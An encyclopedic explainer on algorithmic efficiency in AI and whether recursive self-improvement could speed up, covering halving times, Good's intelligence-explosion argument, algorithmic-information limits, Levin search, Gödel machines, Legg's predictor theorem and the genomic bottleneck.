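# Algorithmic efficiency gains and the speed of recursive self-improvement in AI

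## Algorithmic efficiency and the feedback loop

In artificial intelligence (AI), algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method produces an equally good system with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. A growing number of researchers use AI to look for such methods. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. This makes possible a feedback loop in which a better method yields a better or cheaper AI system, which then helps find the next method. The loop's speed, and whether it could keep going on a fixed stock of chips, depend partly on how much computing power, how many parameters and how much code a given level of ability needs.

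### Training, running and testing

Most AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplication and addition whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Programmers write the code that lays out the chain, and training sets the parameters. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language model is first trained to predict what comes next in passages of text. A later stage, called post-training, adjusts the model further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems.

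"Compute" means computing power, which researchers usually count in arithmetic operations. Training compute is the number of operations used to produce a model. For a language model, it grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Inference compute is the amount needed each time the finished model is run. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, often by training trial models to see whether a change helps.

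All of these draw on the same chips, so a company with a fixed stock that uses more for one has less for the others. Automated research increases this competition because AI researchers themselves run on inference compute. Running twice as many of them can leave less computing power for testing their ideas.

### Efficiency and effective compute

Efficiency can rise in training or in inference, and a gain in one need not bring a gain in the other. Most published measurements concern training. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains training efficiency with a graph. Training compute is on the horizontal axis and ability is on the vertical axis, with a curve for each method. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so the same ability takes less compute. The efficiency gain is the factor by which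 the required compute falls. The shift also means that a developer who uses the same amount of compute as before gets a more able model.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a training method is four times as efficient as an older one, a run of 10²⁴ operations with it is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁴ operations with the older method. Growth rates multiply in the same way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency also grew 2.8-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 11.5-fold a year. With budgets frozen, it would grow only 2.8-fold, and even that figure assumes that efficiency gains don't depend on growing budgets. The same paper gives reasons to think that they largely do.

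The definition is imprecise. "Algorithmic" is a loose term because the measured gains include better training data as well as better algorithms, and Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for most of them. The phrase "fixed level of performance" is also ambiguous. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the measured rate of progress may depend on which test is used. It can also depend on the level of performance chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that using the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as the standard tends to give a slower rate of progress than a more demanding standard would.

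A single efficiency factor is also accurate only if a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Some methods are scale-dependent and save a larger proportion in larger training runs, so their efficiency gain is greater for a large company than for a university laboratory.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is an awkward case for measuring algorithmic efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, the language model it learned from, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. The usual accounting treats this as an efficiency gain of more than thirty times, but it excludes the compute used to train BERT. Epoch AI also notes that distillation doesn't let anyone reach a higher ability than before on the largest budget already in use. It produces catch-up progress, a fall in the compute needed to match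 what an earlier model could already do. This matters for a feedback loop because distilling an existing AI researcher would produce useful copies that need less compute, but not a more capable researcher.

### Halving times

Some authors report the pace of efficiency gains as a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. Others give a doubling time for effective compute, which is the same number seen from the other side, and others again a yearly factor. To turn a halving time of *h* months into a yearly factor, count the halvings in a year and raise two to that power:

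$$\text{yearly factor} = 2^{12/h}$$

If the compute needed halves every 8 months, it halves 12/8 = 1.5 times a year. It falls by a factor of 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.83, each year, a drop of about 65%. The halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of this yearly factor, so a tenfold yearly gain means a halving time of about 3.6 months.

| Halving time | Factor after one year | Factor after five years |
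|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 | 13 |
| 12 months | 2.0 | 32 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 102 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 181 |
| 7.5 months | 3.0 | 256 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 1,024 |
| 4 months | 8.0 | 32,768 |

The last column shows that similar halving times don't amount to agreement, because small differences compound. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post on language models, converts three published figures to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Over five years, the 6-month halving time implies an efficiency gain more than five times as large as the 8-month one.

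### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician, described the feedback loop in a 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, long before the measurements of algorithmic efficiency. He supposed that engineers might first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. Once the machine had been educated and had learned how it was made, they could set it to work on a successor, which Good imagined as "far more economical and larger". His guess for the date was 1978.

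The most often quoted version of the feedback loop argument is from I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

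The claims in this passage differ greatly in strength. The claim that machines can design better machines nearly follows from the definition. People built the ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so with the same resources it should be able to build a machine at least as good as itself, and presumably a better one. The argument leaves open how much better. Good's definition also compares the machine with "any man" rather than with all people together. A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers, and a machine could outperform each of them individually without outperforming the whole staff. Many copies of the machine might close that gap, but the argument would then need a premise about what each copy costs to run, which the definition doesn't supply.

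The claim that the process repeats is only implicit in Good, as the philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, makes it explicit, describing each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn. For the chain to continue, each machine has to be better than the last at designing machines, not just at other tasks such as writing poetry.

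Nothing so far implies that the process speeds up. A chain of ever better machines could continue without end even if each step took ten times as long as the one before. Good used the word "explosive" in 1962 and explained in a note that he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which describes a high speed rather than an increasing one. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

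### Recursive self-improvement and its possible outcomes

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build successors that are better at building further successors, so that the gains of one cycle feed the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2001 and 2007 about improvement in a system's capacity to improve, as distinct from improvement at its tasks. The process does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers that can improve recursively as a whole, and adds that growing AI participation in research does not by itself show that this is happening.

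With hardware fixed, algorithmic efficiency gains can speed up AI research in two ways. Higher training efficiency produces a more capable model with the same training compute. Higher inference efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Ord defines total AI labour as the compute devoted to the work multiplied by the AI's computational efficiency, so doubling efficiency doubles the research staff without new chips. He notes that models based on this second route describe an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and do not model an actual explosion of *intelligence*.

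Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any such process, whether it explodes, speeds up progress by some multiple, or quickly fizzles out. To see how much these outcomes differ, suppose that efficiency has been doubling every eight months and that AI assistance cuts the next doubling to four months.

- If every later doubling also takes four months, the assistance has brought a one-off speed-up. Five doublings take 20 months instead of 40, and the pace then stays where it is.
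- If each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, progress accelerates, and five doublings take about 12 months.
- If each takes a quarter longer than the one before, the gain fizzles. Five doublings take about 33 months, and the fifth alone takes nearly ten, which is slower than before the AI arrived. This can happen because the old pace relied on a growing research field, and the example adds no staff.

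All of these paths begin with the same four-month doubling, so a company that finds its research going twice as fast can't tell from that alone which path it is on. The path depends on whether research labour grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this threshold as a reproduction number, similar to the one used for epidemics. When the number is above one, gains amplify from cycle to cycle. On that account, no particular level of intelligence triggers the transition.

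Writers use "intelligence explosion" to mean either very fast progress or progress that keeps accelerating. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, which could arguably include a single large jump in speed. The glossary of the survey *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes each round of AI development as going "faster and better than the last time" and the result as exponential growth. In the strict sense, though, exponential growth has a constant doubling time, as in the one-off case above.

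In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that automated researchers would make AI progress much faster than it is today. They treat whether progress would keep accelerating as a separate question. In this stricter sense, a software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with computing hardware and human staff held fixed.

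### What "small" means

Efficiency is often described as getting more out of a smaller system. Size can be measured by the length of a system's source code, the number of its parameters, or the computing power needed to train or run it, and a system that is small by one measure can be huge by another.

A model's code takes up far less space than its parameters. A program of a million characters fills about a megabyte, while twenty billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 40 gigabytes, or forty thousand times as much. Short code can still require a lot of computation, because the core of a training program is a loop, and the text of a loop is the same length whether it runs ten times or a trillion. Theorists use a stricter measure of code length called algorithmic information, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. This measure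 also ignores how long the program runs.

Parameter count is also an unreliable guide to training compute. DistilBERT has only 40% fewer parameters than BERT, but training it took less than a thirtieth of the compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, has roughly 20 billion parameters, while its GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. Yet Epoch AI estimates that both took the same level of compute to train, and the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

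The same care applies to the designer (the system that designs, trains or analyses) and the product (the system it works on). A designer with few parameters might still run for months and use a great deal of experiment compute while working on its product. Questions about the loop therefore need to specify what is being measured. Can the designer be much smaller than the product in code, parameters or computing power? How compact can intelligence be, in the sense of the shortest description that can produce it given training data and computation? How fast do efficiency gains come, and would they compound if the number of chips and human staff stopped growing?

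## Theory: can a small system design a larger one?

Living things show that a maker need not be more complicated than what it makes. Organisms produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution they have produced far more complicated ones. The mathematician John von Neumann recognized this, but he also gave a reason to expect the opposite. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus rules for carrying out the work, which suggests that the builder must be the more complicated of the two. If this were true of all makers, every machine in a chain would be simpler than the one before, and recursive self-improvement would be impossible.

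### Von Neumann's threshold

According to the university lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann presented his answer in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He proposed that machines with too few parts can build only simpler machines, while machines above some threshold can build others as complicated as themselves or more so. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, if each part was about as simple as a switch or a girder, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also never defined "complication" exactly.

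He did work out how a machine might reproduce itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the design. The machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller. It also carries a blueprint of these three components. The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint and the constructor build a new set of components from loose parts, then attaches a copy of the blueprint to the new machine. Because the copier can duplicate the blueprint without a description of it, the blueprint doesn't have to describe itself, which would require endless nested descriptions.

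The same constructor can build a machine larger than itself if it has a longer blueprint. In von Neumann's scheme, that blueprint can come from mutation. If the blueprint also describes an extra component that plays no part in reproduction, random changes to that part pass to the offspring, and selection can keep the useful ones. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes this as a potential for evolution towards progressively more complex machines. This is enough to refute the idea that complexity can only decline, but it isn't evidence that a machine can invent a better design on purpose.

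The ability to make one's equal also doesn't imply the ability to improve without limit, as Hall (2007) points out in *Self-improving AI*. Hall looked for a threshold in learning. He observed that chimpanzees learn but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI, and that for decades self-improving programs had stalled at a low level. He contrasted these with the scientific community, which shows no sign of an upper bound on what it can learn even though every scientist has limits. He found this the most compelling argument, and inferred that human-level machines could be combined into an equivalent of science. The example supports the claim that a large group with instruments and a world to observe keeps learning, but it doesn't show how small a designer can be.

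Zhang and colleagues apply von Neumann's threshold to language models. They conjecture that a system can sustain self-modification only if it can form and use an adequate description of its own workings, and they find no evidence that current models can do so. The conjecture is about systems that modify themselves completely. A language model doesn't need access to its own weights to write a training program for its successor, so even if the conjecture is right, it may not apply to the feedback loop in AI companies.

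### Algorithmic information

Algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, gives "complicated" one exact meaning. In symbols, the algorithmic information of an object *x* is

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

where *U* is a fixed general-purpose computer and |*p*| is the length of a program *p* in bits. A different computer or programming language changes the figure by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two.

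A few lines of code can print a trillion digits of pi. If the code is 300 characters long, the output is more than three billion times as long, but it contains at most 300 characters of algorithmic information because the program describes it completely. Adding one zero to the program would make it print ten trillion digits. By contrast, almost every string of a trillion random digits needs a program about as long as the string, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description at least *k* + 1 bits shorter than itself.

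A program can therefore print a second program larger than itself. But if the first program takes no input, the second can't contain more algorithmic information than the first, apart from a small constant, because anyone who has the first can get the second by running it.

Training a neural network is also a computation, but one with inputs. Someone who had the training code, the data and a record of every random choice, such as the initial parameter values and the order of the examples, could rerun the training and recover the same weights. So

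$$K(\text{weights}) \le K(\text{code}) + K(\text{data}) + K(\text{random choices}) + \text{small terms}$$

If a megabyte of code trains the 40-gigabyte network mentioned earlier, the code can account for only a tiny part of the information the weights have room to hold. Any further information must come from the data or from chance, and the programmer doesn't need to know any of it. A programmer who speaks no Finnish can train a model to translate it, because the text supplies the vocabulary and grammar. Similarly, a genome can be a short description of a brain partly because experience supplies much of what the brain comes to contain.

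The inequality sets an upper limit but does not measure ability. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. A comment on the forum post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* compares AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10²⁰ games. Their source code differs only in the about four characters that set the number of games, so the two have almost the same algorithmic information. The version trained on 10²⁰ games plays far better, and nobody has to wait for those games to be played again before using it.

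*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) treats this missing quantity, the work needed to get from a short description to its output, as a separate measure. Its example is a table of chess endgames that lists every position with a few pieces as won, drawn or lost. The table has a short description because the rules of chess determine all of it, but generating it takes extensive computation. Once the table exists, a chess program can look positions up. A designer that produces things like this table adds no information but saves its successor a great deal of work.

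### Designers that search

A short program can also find designs that nobody has given it, if it has enough time. Leonid Levin, a computer scientist, described a general method in 1973. Levin search runs all possible programs side by side and divides the running time among them by length. A program of ℓ bits gets a share of 2⁻ˡ (with *l* = ℓ), so each extra bit halves the share. Whenever a program finishes, the search tests its output, and it stops when an output passes. If some program of ℓ bits would produce a passing output within *t* steps, including the test, then

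$$\text{search time} \lesssim 2^{\ell} \times t$$

up to a small constant factor. The search itself fits in a page or so of code, and nobody has to know in advance what the successful program looks like.

The search takes about 2 to the power of ℓ times as long as running the successful program, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. If that program has 20 bits and runs in one second, the search takes about 12 days. At 30 bits it takes 34 years. A program of a hundred characters has 800 bits, which makes the factor a 241-digit number. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that brute force might discover a program able to start improving itself if the smallest such program is very small, but even a hundred characters would be far too long for this kind of search.

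Marcus Hutter reduced the multiplying factor in a 2002 paper, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. His algorithm searches all possible proofs in a formal system for ones showing that a program solves the given problem within some time bound. Meanwhile, it runs the program with the best bound found so far. The total time is at most about five times the bound for the fastest such program, plus the time spent searching for proofs. The search time doesn't grow with the problem, but it grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a large enough problem, the algorithm is close to the best that anyone could prove correct, but no problem that people actually have is large enough.

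The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which uses proof search to improve any part of its own code, including the proof searcher. *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* describes how the machine starts with axioms about its hardware, its entire initial code and a utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. Part of the code searches for a proof that some rewrite would be useful according to the utility function, and the machine carries out the rewrite as soon as it finds one. The proof must show that making the rewrite is better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, so the machine passes over a small gain when further search has higher expected utility.

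A Gödel machine is a strict form of recursive self-improvement, and a short program is enough to begin it. The machine changes itself only when it has a proof that the change is an improvement, and that guarantee is only as good as its axioms. It could plausibly prove that one sorting routine is faster than another, but whether a new training method will predict unseen text better depends on facts about text that the axioms don't contain. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove the general principle that whatever it proves is true. A Gödel machine therefore can't approve a successor simply because the successor will act only on proofs in the same system. Yampolskiy lists this among the obstacles to self-improvement, though it doesn't rule out proofs about particular rewrites.

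Universal methods are slow because they assume almost nothing about the problem. A search can be much faster if its results so far indicate where to look next. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) defines one class of self-improving systems and reports simulations of a restricted version in which running time grew with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Running time grows this way when each step discards a fixed share of the remaining candidates. If each step discarded half, a trillion candidates would take about 40 steps. So efficient self-improvement is possible in a suitable space of designs. Experiments with working systems that design networks can test whether AI designs form such a space.

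### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked how simple a general predictor could be. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. He gives it unlimited time, memory and data, and then proves that any predictor *p* able to learn every sequence of algorithmic information up to *n* bits must itself have

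$$K(p) > n - c$$

for some constant *c*.

For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the previous digits. The program that generates this sequence is just the predictor plus a few lines of code, so the sequence contains hardly more information than the predictor does. A simple predictor therefore fails on at least one simple sequence, and a predictor that succeeds on every sequence generated by a program of up to *n* bits can't be much shorter than *n* bits. Legg also shows that this bound is nearly exact, since a predictor of *n* bits plus a term that grows with log *n* is enough.

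Combined with the limit on what programs can print, this restricts what small designers can produce. A designer of a thousand bits, working without outside information, can't produce a predictor that learns every sequence of up to a million bits. But this restriction depends mostly on the requirement to learn *every* sequence. A trivial program can learn a sequence that repeats a random block of a million digits, even though the sequence contains far more information than the program.

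Legg also proves that a single small predictor can learn every sequence that a computer can generate reasonably fast. Here, "reasonably fast" means that, for large enough *n*, generating the first *n* digits takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a long predictor. If the regularities in the world's data can be computed reasonably fast, the theorem allows for a short program that learns them all.

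That small predictor is useless in practice because it runs every program of up to *n* bits before guessing digit *n* + 1, which takes around 10³⁰ steps by the fiftieth digit. Legg's argument also applies to predictors with a time limit. Every small, fast predictor fails on some sequence that is itself simple and fast to generate. Designers of real systems therefore have to choose which regularities their systems learn well.

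More data from the same sequence doesn't remove the bound, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited supply. The bound applies only to the program that the predictor starts with. The predictor can store any amount of what it learns, so the theorem sets no minimum for the number of parameters in a trained network or for the ratio of a designer's code size to its product's size.

Legg's last theorem shows that in any consistent formal system there is a value of *n* beyond which no one can prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence up to *n* bits, even though such predictors exist. He puts this value on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices. A Gödel machine would therefore never reach such a predictor by proving that it had this ability. Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

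### Closed programs and outside data

Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, considered a program that improves itself without help. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney, 2008) excludes simulations in which agents receive outside information on how to improve, or in which random changes are selected by a standard the agents didn't choose. In Mahoney's later formal version, as reported by Yampolskiy, a program P₁ prints a program P₂ that does better on a fixed numerical goal, P₂ prints P₃, and so on. Mahoney found that the algorithmic information in the *n*th program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

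The reason is short. To recreate the *n*th program, one needs only the first program and the number *n*, and then runs the chain until it gets there. So

$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + \log_2 n + \text{smaller terms}$$

A billion rounds of self-improvement could add about 40 bits in total, enough to encode five characters of text. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

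This follows if knowledge means algorithmic information, but a system can gain ability without gaining information. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a hypothetical program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner of their competition. The winner could be intricate and highly capable, but it contains no more algorithmic information than the program, because the rules of the tournament already determine it. Conversely, adding random bits to a system raises its algorithmic information without making it better at anything. *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that a program that reasons badly in many particular ways can take more information to specify than one that reasons well, so an improved successor might contain less.

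Yampolskiy also offers a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose that a program can't solve a certain problem. If it could rewrite itself into a program that can, the rewriting would count as part of its own solution, so it could solve the problem after all. *Complexity and Intelligence* dismisses this style of argument by remarking that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". The proof depends on ignoring time. A program might need a century to build a successor, but once the successor exists, it can solve the problem in a second. Sunehag accordingly defines a recursive gain in terms of work, as one in which a system helps produce a successor that can achieve a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources.

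The argument from information is still partly right. A closed system can't work out by thought alone how a coin landed in another room, and it can't build a successor that knows. Facts about languages, proteins or customers are largely like this. Once a program can read data, Mahoney's assumption fails and the bound gains another term, the information in everything read so far. A gigabyte of measurements can add up to eight billion bits, compared with 40 for a billion rounds without new data. Experimental results also add information. If a designer tests 1,000 candidates in the real world and keeps the best, the outcome adds at most about ten bits, but this information is about which designs work.

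AI companies are open in this sense even if they buy no more chips and hire no more staff, because their systems can still read new text and test designs on real tasks. But outside data doesn't help with everything. *Complexity and Intelligence* argues that looking at the stars is a good way to find out where one is but a poor way to learn mathematics that one couldn't have worked out without them.

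Neither result gives a useful minimum size for a designer. In *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, Mahoney suggests that the lower bound might be the algorithmic complexity of the hardware or programming language plus a model of the environment. He says the complexity of that model is unknown.

### Checking, testing and undecidability

Analysing a system can take much less work than designing it, because a solution is often easier to check than to find. Sunehag gives the simple case of a test that accepts exactly one string of *n* binary digits. Checking a candidate takes one test, but trying the candidates in order may take 2ⁿ tests to find the right one, or about 1.1 trillion for *n* = 40. Each digit supplied as a hint halves that number, so ten digits reduce it to about a billion. A better method might exploit the structure of the test and avoid most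 of the search. Nobody knows whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which is the P versus NP question.

In mathematics, a small program can verify the work of a very large system, because a proof checker goes through the finished proof without repeating the search for it. Sunehag recounts OpenAI's September 2026 report that roughly 10,000 AI agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, writing about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over 88 hours. The release included a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

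Testing a trained network can also take little effort. A tester needs roughly 10,000 randomly chosen questions with known answers to estimate a network's accuracy on one kind of question to within about one percentage point. The number is the same for a network with a million parameters as for one with a trillion, although the larger network takes more compute to run. But the estimate covers only questions of that kind. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program better at chess with one better at poker, and notes that nobody knows how a system could test for intelligence above its own level.

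In AI research, checking an idea can take far more computing power than producing it. A new training method may take an afternoon to write, but finding out whether it is more efficient means training models with it, and a small trial may miss an improvement that depends on scale. A designer that runs on little compute therefore still needs compute for experiments.

Some questions can't be solved by any general method, however much computing power is available. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for improvement, that no procedure can decide in every case whether a modification makes a program better. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that is always right about all programs,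 but one can still prove things about a particular program, or run it for an hour and observe what it does. Yampolskiy reads the theorem more broadly, to mean that one can't test an arbitrary program for a property such as being very intelligent.

According to *Complexity and Intelligence*, a program that can determine whether any program up to a certain length will halt can't be much shorter than that length. So a small analyser can't solve the halting problem for all larger programs, but it can still answer some questions about many of them. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, routinely check properties of programs much longer than themselves. They do this by rejecting any program they can't verify, including some that would have run correctly, so programmers write code in a form the compiler can check. Training doesn't put a large neural network's weights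 into a comparable form, so analysts have to rely mainly on testing its behaviour.

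## How much code intelligence needs

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that about sixty programmers as fast as himself, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, might finish an intelligent program in fifty years. Their program would be roughly a billion binary digits long, or 125 megabytes, which Hall thinks is probably too low. As a quicker method, Turing proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers would only have to write the mechanism and the program could learn the rest from experience.

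The length of the code behind intelligence matters for recursive self-improvement because an AI system could read and rewrite a short program in minutes. It would have much more to work through if intelligence is instead a vast collection of separate skills.

### The genome as a limit

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds, so recording it takes 2 bits:

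$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 775 \text{ megabytes}$$

A list of the brain's connections would need far more space. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives the adult brain about 86 billion neurons, and a common estimate for the synapses between them is 100 trillion. The list would have to identify the neuron at the far end of each synapse, and picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits:

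$$10^{14} \times 36 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits} \approx 450 \text{ terabytes}$$

This is nearly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, and the list doesn't include connection strengths. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the mismatch at at least six orders of magnitude. The genome must therefore hold rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections.

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this constraint the "genomic bottleneck". He argues that most animal behaviour comes from brain wiring that the genome specifies in compressed form, rather than from clever learning algorithms, and that this inherited structure lets young animals learn quickly.

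*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) imitates the bottleneck in artificial networks by using a small network as the genome of a larger one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons in the larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair generates the whole network. An inner loop trains the larger network on a task, as an animal learns during its life, and an outer loop then adjusts the small network, as evolution adjusts a genome. Before any training of their own, some of the generated networks performed nearly as well as fully trained ones, although the small networks that encoded them were several orders of magnitude smaller.

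*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for networks with memory. Its tasks included judging whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones (parity). The generated networks did as well as directly trained ones and had much more compressible weights. Both experiments used small tasks, so they demonstrate the principle but don't show how short a description of general intelligence could be.

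The part of the genome that matters for the brain may be much smaller than 775 megabytes. Protein-coding sequences take up less than 20 megabytes, although other sequences help shape the brain by controlling where and when genes act. But a genome works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry does much of the building. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, suggested in a reply that parts of the brain's algorithm therefore lie outside the genes. A programmer would need to reproduce only the brain's computation, not the chemistry that builds it, so 775 megabytes is still a plausible, though unproven, ceiling.

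Byrnes (2025) and Zador draw different conclusions from the same arithmetic. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections, whereas Zador emphasises structure already present at birth. The genome has room for either a short general learner or a large stock of specialised circuits, so its size rules out little besides an explicit wiring diagram.

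### The cost of search and the role of experience

A short program can still be very hard to find. Nervous systems evolved over hundreds of millions of years, through selection among all the animals that lived. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that repeating this search would take around 10⁴¹ operations. A comment under *Foom & Doom 1* estimates the computation in one human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. If both figures are right, repeating the search would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ times as much computation as one lifetime.

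Engineers probably won't have to repeat all of evolution's search. They can test a component on its own and borrow ideas from neuroscience. Their training methods also calculate which way to adjust every parameter, whereas natural selection acts only on how many offspring an animal leaves. But the size of the genome doesn't show how much of the search they can skip.

The genome also describes a newborn, who can't yet talk or count. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that evolved expectations and earlier experience explain much of people's ability to learn from few examples. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. But the child has also spent years seeing, hearing and touching things. A comment under the essay cites an estimate that the senses collect about a billion bits a second.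 Over 19 years of waking life, that would be around 4 × 10¹⁷ bits, more than 60 million times the genome's capacity, although most of it is redundant.

The essay also describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game. Players finished the original in under two minutes but needed more than twenty for the disguised version. Much of their apparent speed at learning the original came from already knowing what ladders, keys and monsters are for.

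Byrnes argued in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* that the volume of sensory data can't explain human intelligence. He thinks nearly all of that data is visual, yet people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else. This is a good objection to counting raw bits, but blind people still learn for years through touch, sound and conversation.

*AI self-improvement is possible* goes further and argues from the length of human childhood that a child's brain uses simple systems to build more capable ones, which would be self-improvement from a compact start. According to the essay, humans take longer to grow up than any other animal, a large evolutionary disadvantage that presumably brings some benefit. Human reaction times resemble those of animals of similar size, so the delay probably doesn't come from signals having to pass through more layers of neurons.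 A commenter's more ordinary explanation is that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, so much of the brain's growth has to wait until after birth.

### Source code and weights

A language model is also large but has a short description, and both sizes are easier to measure. A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote a minimal program called nanoGPT that defines the network in one file of about 300 lines and trains it with another of about the same length. It can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in about four days on eight data-centre chips.

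At 40 characters a line, these two files come to 24 kilobytes, so the genome is about 30,000 times as long. A few settings in the code determine the network's size, so a description of a trillion-parameter version would be hardly any longer. Its weights would take up about 80 million times as much space as the code.

nanoGPT's 600 lines rely on PyTorch, a large software library that does the arithmetic, calculates how to adjust each parameter and sends the work to the chips. Much of PyTorch's code is there for speed and general use rather than for the method itself. Another of Karpathy's projects, llm.c, trains GPT-2 without PyTorch in about 1,000 lines of C, but that version runs on an ordinary processor and is far too slow for a large model. Companies also need code to collect and filter text, coordinate thousands of chips, recover from failures and carry out post-training. A commenter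 under *Foom & Doom 1* guesses that the source code behind a modern data centre for language models exceeds a gigabyte, which would make it longer than the genome.

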